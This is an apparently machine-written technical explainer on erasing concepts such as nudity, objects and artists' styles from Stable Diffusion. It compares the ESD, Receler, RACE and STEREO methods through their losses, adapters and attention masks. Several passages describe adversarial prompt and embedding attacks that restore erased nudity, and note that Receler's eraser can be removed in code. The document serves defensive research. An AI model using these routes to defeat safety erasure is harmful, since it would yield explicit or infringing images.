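# Lightweight erasers trained against adversarial prompts in text-to-image models: Receler, RACE and STEREO

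## How image generators read a prompt and how a concept is erased

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as an object, nudity, or an artist's style. The person erasing this target concept names it with a word or short phrase. Most research on the technique uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator with public code and weights. Its makers trained it on images scraped from the web, including pornography and copyrighted art.

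Developers first tried to block unsafe pictures with a filter, which came with the original release of Stable Diffusion, but anyone running the code could switch it off. For version 2.0, they removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts in the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) benchmark, which were written by real users. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), instead adjusts the finished model in 1,000 small training steps and needs no images. Receler and RACE reuse its training loss, and STEREO adapts it.

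### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, and can turn a latent back into a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors called a text embedding. The U-Net does the generating and works only on latents. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million.

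The U-Net has one job, which is to predict noise. In training, the developers take the latent of a real image, mix in random noise $\epsilon$ to a degree set by a timestep $t$, and give the U-Net the noisy latent $x_t$ together with the embedding $c$ of the image's caption. They then adjust the weights $\theta$ to make the squared error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

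Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent and the program removes part of it. After a few dozen steps (often 50), the decoder turns the resulting latent into a picture. The picture's content depends only on the random starting point and these predictions, so most erasure methods try to change the predictions.

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one vector for each. The U-Net receives these vectors rather than words, and it accepts any vectors of the right size, even ones that no sentence would produce. Several attacks on erased models depend on this.

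The vectors enter the picture through cross-attention layers, which Rombach and colleagues added to the U-Net in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Each such layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here the queries $Q$ come from the image features, one for each location, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt, one of each per token. For each location, the layer compares the query with every key, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Where a car is taking shape, the token "car" typically receives much of the weight. A token's weights across all locations form a rough map of where that word affects the image.

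Gandikota and colleagues compared what these layers contribute by generating two similar pictures of cars from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features when the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, in which image locations exchange information with one another, contributed whether or not the word was there. So part of what the model has learned about cars is stored in weights whose effect doesn't depend on any particular word in the prompt.

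### Classifier-free guidance

A U-Net that simply follows its conditional prediction tends to follow the prompt loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They train one network to predict noise both with the condition and without it, by feeding it an empty token in place of the condition part of the time. In a text-to-image model an empty caption does this work. At generation time the program asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

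$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big)$$

The first term is the unconditional prediction. The bracketed term is the change the prompt makes to that prediction, and the guidance scale $\alpha$, which is larger than 1, multiplies this change. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale of 7.5 for all its generated images.

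### The ESD loss

ESD turns the same arithmetic around. Gandikota and colleagues begin with the distribution of images that they would like the edited model to have. Write $P^*$ for the original model, which stays frozen, and $P$ for the edited one:

$$P(x) \propto \frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

The denominator is large for images that the original model would readily label as the target concept $c$, so these images become improbable, while images with no trace of $c$ keep most of their probability. The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

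Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla \log P(x) = \nabla \log P^*(x) - \eta\,\nabla \log P^*(c\,|\,x)$$

Bayes' rule replaces the last term. Since $P^*(c\,|\,x) = P^*(x\,|\,c)\,P^*(c)/P^*(x)$, and $P^*(c)$ does not depend on $x$, its gradient is $\nabla \log P^*(x\,|\,c) - \nabla \log P^*(x)$. Each remaining gradient is one that a diffusion model already estimates: a result known as Tweedie's formula makes it proportional to a noise prediction, with the same factor for every term at a given timestep, so the factor cancels. What remains is a target for the edited model's noise prediction:

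$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big)$$

This is classifier-free guidance with a scale of $-\eta$, hence the name negative guidance. The loss is the squared distance to that target:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

In each training step, the edited model produces a partly denoised latent, using the target concept as its prompt. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the concept and once without. The program combines the two predictions into a training target and adjusts the edited weights slightly to bring the edited model's prediction closer to it. All the information about the concept comes from the frozen model, which is why *CRCE* (2025) describes ESD as self-distillation.

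The last choice is which weights to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' styles. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and barely changes the styles of other painters. ESD-u trains everything except the cross-attention layers and acts on the concept however the prompt is worded, so they prefer it for nudity. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed aspects of that style from images in the styles of other artists.

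The later methods keep the target but change other parts of the procedure. Huang and colleagues freeze the U-Net and use the loss to train a small added module, the eraser. Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, train the network's own weights but shift the embedding that the edited model receives. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, split the bracketed difference into two components and rescale one of them.

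ESD remains a standard point of comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, runs it as a baseline at strength 1. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer (*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2025), and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies erasure to models trained with a different scheme, flow matching. Kim and Qi warn that methods designed to edit one diffusion network must be changed or redesigned to fit another. This applies to Receler, RACE and STEREO, which were all built on the U-Net.

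### A worked example

A real prediction contains many thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for each of them, so one will do. Suppose the frozen model's unconditional prediction is 0.2 and its prediction for the prompt "car" is 0.5. With strength 1 the training target is

$$0.2 - 1 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$$

The word "car" used to push the prediction up by 0.3. After successful training it pushes the prediction down by 0.3.

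Guidance then enlarges the effect. At scale 7.5 the original model uses

$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 2.45$$

The erased model, if training has hit the target exactly and left the unconditional prediction alone, uses

$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.1 - 0.2) = -2.05$$

The first value is 2.25 above the unconditional prediction and the second is 2.25 below it, so at every step the erased model pushes the image away from cars about as strongly as the original pushed it towards them.

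Guidance enlarges mistakes in the same way. If training stops early and leaves the prediction for "car" at 0.3, only 0.1 of the original push remains, but the guided value is $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.1 = 0.95$, well on the car side. The model can therefore still draw a visible car when the erasure is nearly complete as measured by the loss.

### Why the concept comes back

The derivation describes all the images that the edited model should produce, but the loss constrains only what the model predicts when its prompt is $c$. Suppose the prompt "jeep" leads to an embedding at which the U-Net still predicts 0.5. The loss for "car" can then be exactly zero while guidance with "jeep" gives 2.45, as it did before erasure. Whether the erasure spreads from "car" to "jeep" depends on how far the two embeddings share the weights that training changed, and the loss does not require them to share any.

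Huang and colleagues argue that editing only the key and value projections of cross-attention cuts the link between one piece of text and the image. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) makes this kind of edit, solving for the new projections directly, without gradual training. A model edited this way to erase "car" can still draw jeeps, because the attention paid to "jeep" is intact. *CRCE* makes a similar criticism of ESD, which removes only the concept it is given and ignores related ones.

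The effect is large, at least in a test by Huang and colleagues, who erased each of ten object classes in turn and had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrases for each. One paraphrase for "airplane" describes a stealth bomber over a desert without using the word. After ESD, an object detector still found the erased class in an average of 17.1% of images with the plain prompt "A photo of" the class and 39.9% with paraphrases. UCE did about the same, with averages of 17.1% and 42.4%. Harder prompts don't explain the rise, because the unedited model drew the object less often from paraphrases (87.9%) than from plain prompts (96.1%). The gap varies a good deal by class. With ESD, the figure rose from 44.0% to 81.3% for "automobile" but only from 14.0% to 18.0% for "cat".

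Someone might paraphrase an erased concept by accident, whereas an adversarial prompt is an input optimised to bring the concept back. It may consist of words, often in odd combinations, or of vectors fed straight to the U-Net. Such vectors, called a soft prompt, can be adjusted freely and need not match any word. Adversarial prompts can do far more damage than paraphrases. Kim, Min and Yang tested an ESD model with "nudity" erased on 142 prompts from I2P. The model produced nudity for 14% of the original prompts and for 80% after an optimiser had altered them.

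This casts doubt on one of the original claims for ESD, that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. Gandikota and colleagues were thinking of the safety filter, which a user can delete, and in that respect they were right, because an erased model has no separate part to remove. But an attacker with access to the weights can also search for inputs that still produce the old predictions.

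Erasing a list of synonyms along with the target concept leaves the model open to attack, because the list covers only some points in the embedding space and the vectors between them remain available. Srivatsan and colleagues tried this with "church", switching at random between the word and its synonyms during training. The erasure worked on ordinary prompts, but an attack that searches the embedding space made the model generate churches again.

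### Searching and erasing as one problem

If a hand-written list is too short, the training procedure can look for the dangerous inputs itself. Srivatsan and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, which in slightly simplified notation reads

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{p}\;\Pr\big(\text{the image from prompt } p \text{ and weights } \theta \text{ shows the target concept}\big)$$

The probability is over the random noise from which generation starts. The inner part holds the model fixed and searches for the prompt $p$ that most reliably restores the concept. The outer part then changes the model to make that prompt less effective. After that change, a different prompt may work best, so the two steps normally alternate. The idea comes from adversarial training of image classifiers, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to fool it.

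Nobody solves this problem exactly. Computing the probability would mean generating many complete images for every candidate prompt and judging each one, so the methods use errors in noise prediction instead, which take much less computation. The inner search is also incomplete. If it misses a region of the embedding space, training may produce a model that is weak there, even though the developers' own measurements look excellent.

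The formula also doesn't measure preservation, which is how well the model still generates everything else. A model that produced grey static for every prompt would solve it perfectly. Each method therefore needs another way to protect the rest of the model's output, and much of the difference between the methods is in how they do this.

### Attacks and measures in the later tables

Five attacks recur in the evaluations. A white-box attack uses the erased model's weights or gradients, and a black-box attack does without them.

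| Attack | Access | Acts on | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Black-box | Words | Uses CLIP alone to find a text prompt that matches a picture of the concept |
| Ring-A-Bell | Black-box | Words | Derives a representation of the concept from CLIP's text encoder and looks for wording close to it |
| P4D (Prompting4Debugging) | White-box | Words | Looks for a prompt that makes the erased model's noise predictions resemble the original model's |
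| UnlearnDiffAtk | White-box | Words | Has a similar aim, but relies on the diffusion model's own capacity to classify images |
| CCE (Circumventing Concept Erasure) | White-box | Embeddings | Applies textual inversion to the erased model |

Textual inversion, in the last row, learns a new embedding vector that makes a frozen model reproduce what a set of example images shows. CCE searches the most freely of the five because its vector need not correspond to any wording. Srivatsan and colleagues point out that most earlier work on robust erasure tested only attacks that made limited changes to the words of the prompt.

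How realistic white-box attacks are depends on how people access the model. Kim and Qi call white-box access rare in practice, which is fair for a hosted service that accepts only typed prompts. But anyone can download Stable Diffusion, and white-box attacks are the main concern for models released that way.

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR). For $N$ adversarial prompts $p_i$, a generator $G$ and a classifier $f$, it is

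$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f(G(p_i)) = \text{target concept}\big)$$

or in words, the share of adversarial prompts whose images the classifier judges to contain the erased concept. Lower is better for the defender. Kim, Min and Yang use NudeNet, a nudity detector, for explicit content and separate image classifiers for styles and objects, so each ASR carries the errors of its detector. Names vary as well: Huang and colleagues report a "failure rate", and Kim and Qi define an "erasure success rate" which, despite its name, is also better when lower.

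Two metrics measure preservation. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance; lower is better) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, using features from an image-recognition network. CLIP score (higher is better) measures how well each image matches its prompt. Researchers usually compute both on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

FID and CLIP scores are hard to compare between papers. For ESD with "nudity" erased, Huang and colleagues report an FID of 15.31 and a CLIP score of 30.24 on 30,000 captions, while Kim, Min and Yang report 18.88 and 0.7931 on 5,000 images. The scores are mainly useful for comparing methods within one table. Even there, a method that barely erases can score well on preservation. In the tables of Huang and colleagues, the best FID, 13.52, belongs to Forget-Me-Not, an early method that reduces the model's attention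 to the concept. That is better than the unedited model's 14.27, but Forget-Me-Not removed only 44.2% of the detected nudity.

Receler and the Concept Pinpoint Eraser keep the original network frozen and train modules attached to it. Receler trains a small eraser attached to the U-Net against soft prompts, while the Concept Pinpoint Eraser trains gated modules against learned text embeddings. RACE and STEREO fine-tune the network's own weights. RACE does so against small, bounded shifts of the target concept's embedding, and STEREO against a set of adversarial prompts collected by an earlier search.

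## Receler's eraser: a small adapter after each cross-attention layer

Receler freezes the roughly 860 million weights of Stable Diffusion's U-Net and trains only the eraser, which adds about 3 million new ones. The eraser is a kind of adapter, a small trainable network inserted into a large frozen one. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, traces adapters to work on image classifiers from 2017 and 2018, which Houlsby and colleagues extended to language models in 2019. Training less than 4% of a language model's parameters this way can match the results of training all of them.

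Adapters normally learn from examples of a new task, but someone erasing a concept has only its name. Huang and colleagues therefore train the eraser with the ESD loss, whose target comes from the frozen network.

### Inside the eraser

Receler adds a small module after each cross-attention layer, and version 1 of Stable Diffusion has 16 such layers. Each module has two linear layers, which are matrix multiplications, with a GELU between them. This smooth function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

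For one location in the image, the computation starts when the cross-attention layer outputs a vector $h$ of 320, 640 or 1,280 numbers, depending on the layer. The first linear layer compresses this vector to 128 numbers, the GELU acts on each of them, and the second linear layer expands the result to the original length. The U-Net then adds this output, $o$, to $h$ and continues with the sum. Leaving out constant terms, this is

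$$o = W_{\text{up}}\,\text{GELU}(W_{\text{down}}\,h), \qquad h' = h + o$$

When $o$ is zero, the layer's result matches the original model's. To remove a car, the module must add an $o$ that cancels or redirects the part of $h$ that would have led to a car.

The narrow middle lets the module change features in at most 128 independent directions. This rules out most of the feature space in a layer with 1,280 numbers per location, but the limit is much looser in layers with 320. The module also handles one location at a time, with the same weights everywhere, so it cannot compare neighbouring parts of the picture. The prompt can affect it only through $h$.

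Huang and colleagues report that the eraser is 0.37% of the U-Net's size in parameters, which matches a count from the layer widths. Five of the 16 cross-attention layers have width 320, five have 640 and six have 1,280, for a total of 12,480. Each unit of width needs 128 weights on the way down and 128 on the way up, which gives $12{,}480 \times 256 = 3{,}194{,}880$ weights, or 0.37% of 860 million. Their project page lists 3.7%, which must be a misplaced decimal point, since an eraser that size would need a middle width of about 1,280. At two bytes per weight, the eraser takes up about 6.4 megabytes and the U-Net 1.7 gigabytes.

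Training time and memory do not shrink in proportion to the number of trained weights. The U-Net's weights stay fixed, but the gradient must still pass back through the network to reach the adapters in its early layers. The savings come mainly from the optimiser, which tracks far fewer weights. In *A Closer Look at Parameter-Efficient Tuning in Diffusion Models*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2023) found that adapters cut memory use and training time by around 30% compared with full fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion.

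### Why the eraser comes after cross-attention

The eraser's position follows from Huang and colleagues' criticism of UCE, which is that a model edited to erase "car" still generates cars when prompted with "jeep". They make the same criticism of Forget-Me-Not, which also intervenes where the network processes the text. An eraser that acts on visual features could remove the car whether the prompt used "car" or "jeep".

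The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. The cross-attention output at each image location is a weighted average of value vectors computed from the prompt, and the U-Net adds the existing image features back afterwards. If the eraser takes the output before that addition, as Huang and colleagues' description suggests, its input is a blend of text information, and the image affects only the weights. The eraser will respond to "jeep" if the value vectors for "jeep" resemble those for "car". The same resemblance would help an edit to the value projection carry over from "car" to "jeep".

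One advantage of this position, in principle, is that the eraser could respond to a description whose words are each harmless alone, because the blend it receives combines several words. UCE's edit instead acts on each token's vector separately. The advantage is only partial, because CLIP has already mixed some context into every vector.

Huang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the eraser's position explains only part of Receler's robustness. If the key and value projections were the main problem, ESD should suffer less from paraphrases than UCE, because both ESD variants train weights outside those projections. But the two did about equally badly. With the eraser alone, without the mask penalty or adversarial prompts, paraphrased prompts still produce the erased object in 34.9% of images, 7.5 percentage points less than with UCE. Part of that difference may also come from stronger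 erasure overall rather than better recognition of paraphrases, and a score on paraphrases alone can't separate the two.

For the adapter's placement, Huang and colleagues cite a study by Xiang and colleagues, who tested ten places from which an adapter could take its input and seven where it could add its output, along with several activation functions and scaling factors. They used two tasks, teaching Stable Diffusion a specific object, such as someone's dog, from fewer than ten pictures and fine-tuning it on 8,189 captioned pictures of flowers.

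The input position mattered most, and the output position had only a weak effect. The activation function and the scaling factor made no significant difference, so Receler's choice of GELU is probably unimportant. The best adapter took its input after cross-attention and added its output just before the next layer. Since both are additions to the same running sum, this is effectively where Receler puts its modules. On the flower pictures, this adapter reached an FID of 24.49, better than the 28.15 of full fine-tuning.

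However, adapters that took the text embedding as input also did well on both tasks, although Huang and colleagues consider the text side the weak place to intervene. Xiang and colleagues also explain differently why these positions work. They compared the noise predictions for two prompts that differed only in a special token for the new object, and found a marked difference when the adapter was in one of the two good positions. These adapters made the model sensitive to a change in the prompt. An eraser that catches paraphrases has to do nearly the opposite and respond the same way to different wordings. The study is good evidence that a small module after cross-attention can steer the image, but it provides no evidence about paraphrases, and neither of its tasks involved removing anything.

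### A separate module or changed weights

RACE and STEREO change the original network's weights but keep its size and shape. RACE continues training from weights that ESD has already changed, while Srivatsan and colleagues describe STEREO's final erasure as a single fine-tuning stage. Kim and colleagues list the lack of additional modules as one of RACE's contributions. This is practical because any program that can load Stable Diffusion can load the result, and each image takes no longer to generate.

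They also object that Receler's adversarial training is confined to its adapter layer and is less versatile than their own approach. This is true of Receler as Huang and colleagues built it, but the training procedure needs only a model that predicts noise and some weights to adjust, and its losses don't require those weights to be in an adapter.

Some modules can add considerable time to image generation. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares several methods with ten concepts erased, on the same type of GPU. Generating an image took 2.2 seconds with ESD and 2.3 with UCE, but 5.1 with SPM, the adapter from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2024), and 4.1 with GLoCE, a small gated module from *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025). Preparing the ten erasures took 6,900 seconds with SPM and 540 with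 ESD. The comparison does not include Receler. Its modules have no gate and may add less time, but ten erasers would still add ten computations after every cross-attention layer.

Erasers for ten concepts add up to about 32 million weights to store, while ten separately fine-tuned copies of the U-Net would add up to 8.6 billion. A service could keep one U-Net in memory and attach whichever erasers each customer needs.

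Freezing the network also makes erasure reversible, since removing the erasers restores the original model exactly. Undoing a change to the network's own weights would require a saved copy of the old ones. In their supplement, Huang and colleagues add an adjustable factor that scales the eraser's output during generation, so an operator can weaken the erasure or switch it off without further training.

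*One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* also argues for adapters, on the grounds that fine-tuning makes a model's parameters drift, which alters images in general and erodes other concepts, especially when someone erases several concepts together. Kim and colleagues saw something similar with RACE, which preserved image quality when erasing artistic styles but reduced it when erasing nudity and objects. One explanation they consider is that erasing nudity and objects requires changes to weights outside cross-attention.

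But an adapter can cause the same kind of damage with every original weight intact. Receler's modules run for every prompt, and any output they produce for an unrelated prompt changes the picture. In the test by Huang and colleagues, the eraser without its two safeguards kept other object classes recognisable in 77.4% of images, compared with 75.9% for ESD, 81.6% for UCE and 87.9% for the unedited model. Freezing the network therefore gave the eraser only a slight advantage over ESD, and UCE preserved more even though it edits weights directly, so the mask penalty has to supply most of the protection.

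The adapter's main weakness is that anyone with the model's weights can leave it out. In this respect it is more like the old safety filter than like ESD. A user can skip the addition of $o$ in the code and recover the complete original generator without searching for an adversarial prompt. With RACE or STEREO, they would have to attack the model or retrain it.

Merging the eraser into the network's existing weights would hide it, but the GELU between its two linear layers makes the eraser nonlinear, so no fixed matrix can reproduce its output for every input. Without the GELU, a developer could combine the two layers into one matrix and multiply it into the attention layer's output projection.

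The eraser's removability matters most to a developer who wants to release a new model's weights but keep the unerased version private. Receler doesn't allow this, because the release would contain the unerased version. Users of a hosted service send only prompts, so they cannot detach the eraser. Removability also matters less for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because its original weights have been public since 2022 and users can download them regardless of the erasure method.

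### Combining erasers

Because each concept has its own eraser, Huang and colleagues can combine erasers after training. They attach several at once and average their outputs. For $n$ erasers with outputs $o_1, \dots, o_n$ at some layer, the result is

$$h' = h + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i$$

Users can choose which erasers to combine without retraining. But during training, the U-Net added each eraser's output at full strength. When two erasers are combined, each acts at half strength, and with ten, each acts at a tenth.

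The worked example for the ESD loss gives an idea of the consequences. There, the unconditional prediction was 0.2, and an eraser that hits the training target lowers the prediction for "car" by 0.6, from 0.5 to −0.1. Suppose that the other erasers output nothing where the car is taking shape, and that the prediction moves in proportion to what the eraser adds. (The second assumption is a simplification, since the rest of the U-Net is far from linear.) Then averaging over $n$ erasers lowers the prediction by $0.6/n$:

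| Erasers attached | Strength of the "car" eraser | Prediction for "car" | Value after guidance at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.10 | −2.05 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.44 | 2.00 |

With two erasers, the prediction for "car" equals the unconditional one, so the word has no effect on the image. The erasure barely works, and only because negative guidance sets the target beyond the unconditional prediction, a margin that the second eraser removes entirely. With three erasers, the word pushes the image towards cars again. With ten, the guided value is 1.8 above the unconditional prediction, compared with 2.25 in the original model, so 80% of the original push has returned.

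A stronger training target would allow more erasers. With negative guidance of strength $\eta$, the eraser lowers the prediction by $0.3\,(1+\eta)$. In this simplified calculation, the word's effect disappears with $n$ erasers when $n = 1 + \eta$. Ten erasers would therefore need a strength of 9, which would probably do much more damage when only one of them was attached.

Adding the outputs without dividing by $n$ would keep every eraser at full strength, but their side effects would add up as well. If each of ten erasers shifts some unrelated feature by 0.05, the sum shifts it by 0.5 and the average by only 0.05. Averaging protects the rest of the image by weakening the erasure. An operator could use the adjustable scaling factor to choose a point in between, although the best setting would vary with the number of erasers and how much they overlap. Erasers for "cat" and "dog", for instance,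 may both respond to the same furry animal, which would make the dilution milder than in the table. A gate that activates a module only for its own concept, as in GLoCE, avoids the problem because inactive modules don't dilute the active ones.

In their main text, Huang and colleagues support the averaging only with example images. These show that some combinations can work, but not how often, or how many erasers can be averaged before the concepts return. Their measurements for several concepts come instead from one model trained on the whole list of harmful concepts in the I2P benchmark, including hate, harassment and violence. It reduced the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 27.0%. A single eraser trained for a list acts at full strength, so this result doesn't carry over to ten averaged erasers.

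### Newer image generators

As of October 2026, Receler appears to have no published version for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. SDXL should be the easiest of the three to adapt it to, because its U-Net, though larger, still has cross-attention layers. The modules could go in the same positions, but they would need new training because the layers differ in number and arrangement.

The supplement to *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* covers the use of SPM, a related adapter, on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is also a U-Net model. *TokenErase* (2026), an eraser that likewise adds few parameters, still works on a U-Net, with attention layers numbered 0 to 15. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports extending S-GRACE, an adversarial method that is not an adapter, to larger diffusion models. None of this shows that Receler's eraser would stay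 robust on another network.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX present a harder problem because they have no separate cross-attention layer. Their joint attention processes the vectors for words and image locations in one operation, so each image location draws on the other locations and the words at the same time. The text vectors also change from layer to layer.

A module could still take the image part of the output as its input, which would then contain information from the rest of the picture as well as the prompt. This might help with paraphrases, since a partly formed car would show up in the input however the user had described it. But it might make the eraser harder to confine, because a change at one location would spread to the others through every later attention layer. Receler's mask penalty would also need a new definition, because it relies on maps of how much attention each location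 gives to the target word, and in joint attention each location's attention is divided among the words and all the image locations.

The ESD loss should transfer more easily. Stable Diffusion's U-Net predicts noise, while models trained with flow matching predict a velocity, a direction in which to move the latent. Negative guidance needs only a prediction with the concept and one without it, and it can combine velocities the same way it combines noise predictions.

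## Confining the erasure to where the concept appears in the image

An eraser trained with the ESD loss alone damages unrelated pictures almost as much as ESD does. The loss covers the whole noise prediction for the prompt "car", and the frozen model's predictions with and without that word can differ in the road and sky as well as the car. The eraser has to change the prediction wherever they differ to match the target.

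Huang and colleagues therefore add a second loss, concept-localized regularization, which penalises eraser output outside the image region where the target concept appears. They find this region from the cross-attention maps that the U-Net already computes. Unlike the attention anchoring loss in the Concept Pinpoint Eraser, this loss doesn't require a choice of other concepts to protect. RACE instead penalises changes to the network's weights.

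### From attention map to penalty

The ESD loss requires the frozen U-Net to predict the noise for the prompt "car". During this prediction, the program saves the cross-attention maps for the token "car" from the layers that work at a quarter of the latent's width and height. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has five such layers among its 16 cross-attention layers. Its latent for a 512-pixel picture is 64 by 64, so these maps are 16 by 16 and each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

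The program averages their maps and compares each cell with a threshold $\tau$ to get a binary mask $M$:

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} A^s, \qquad M_{i,j} = \mathbb{1}\big(\bar A_{i,j} \ge \tau\big)$$

$A^s$ is the map from the $s$-th of the $n$ layers at that resolution, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Huang and colleagues describe $\tau$ only as "pre-defined" and give no value alongside the formula.

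Next, the program enlarges $M$ to each layer's size by bicubic interpolation, which gives $\tilde M$, and computes the penalty:

$$L_{\text{Reg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\|\,o^l \odot (1 - \tilde M)\,\big\|^2$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $o^l$ is the output of the eraser module in layer $l$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Inside the mask, $1 - \tilde M$ is zero, so the eraser can output anything without adding to the loss. Outside it, every output adds its square to the loss. The interpolation blurs the mask's edge, so outputs near the edge are partly penalized. The norm sums over all locations, so layers with more locations contribute more to the loss. A module at full latent resolution outputs about 1.3 million numbers, and one at a quarter of that resolution outputs about 330,000.

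Training adjusts the eraser to reduce both the ESD loss and this penalty. The two conflict outside the mask, where matching the ESD target would require output that the penalty discourages, so the eraser's output there may not fall to zero.

The model with the eraser attached produces the latent in each step. As training succeeds, the latent should contain less and less of a car, and the frozen model's map then marks where that model would still draw one. If no cell reaches the threshold, the mask is empty and the penalty applies to the eraser's entire output.

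### A worked example with two thresholds

Suppose the averaged map has only 4 by 4 cells, with a car in the middle of the picture:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.10 & 0.10 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0.45 & 0.40 & 0.10 \\ 0.15 & 0.60 & 0.55 & 0.20 \\ 0.05 & 0.25 & 0.20 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

A threshold of 0.3 selects the four central cells. A threshold of 0.2 adds one cell to the right of them and two below:

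$$M_{0.3} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&1&1&0 \\ 0&1&1&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_{0.2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&1&1&0 \\ 0&1&1&1 \\ 0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To keep the arithmetic short, take a single layer of the same size, so that the mask needs no enlarging, and let the eraser output one number per location:

$$o = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.7 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 & 0.9 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

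The penalty is the sum of the squared values outside the mask. It is 0.59 with the higher threshold and 0.09 with the lower one. The difference comes from the three cells where the masks disagree, because $0.4^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.50$.

The higher threshold trains the eraser to leave those cells unchanged, even if they contain the car's bumper and wheels, while the lower one lets it alter them without penalty, even if they contain road. The best threshold may also differ between concepts. At each location, the attention weights add up to one across the tokens of the prompt, but the sum of one token's weights across the picture can vary. Unless the program rescales the maps first, a threshold that suits "car" could be too high for another word.

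### Which concepts have a region

Erasure is easiest to confine when the concept is a compact object. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, erasing "cat" from a picture of kittens among daisies removes the kittens and leaves the daisies and bright background much as the original model drew them. In another, two white puppies become two people wearing white furry clothes and gloves, so the eraser can replace an object as well as remove it. These are selected pictures, but they show the behaviour the penalty should encourage.

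The mask confines only the eraser's output. Self-attention and convolutions in later layers pass information between locations, so a change inside the mask can still affect the rest of the picture. The maps are also coarse, and a distant bird may be smaller than one 32-pixel cell. A car's shadow or reflection may fall outside the mask.

An artist's style covers the whole picture. Suppose the map for a painter's name were 0.25 in every cell of the example. With a threshold of 0.2, the mask would cover the entire image and the penalty would be zero, leaving the eraser unrestricted. With a threshold of 0.3, the mask would be empty and the penalty would be 3.34, the sum of all the squares, so it would work against the erasure everywhere. A real map is probably uneven and would exempt only some patches of the image from the penalty.

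Huang and colleagues show pictures in which Receler removes Van Gogh's style, so the penalty does not prevent it from erasing a style. It is less clear how the penalty could protect the rest of the painting, because the subject the user wants to keep and the brushwork they want to remove occupy the same locations, and a mask over locations can't separate them.

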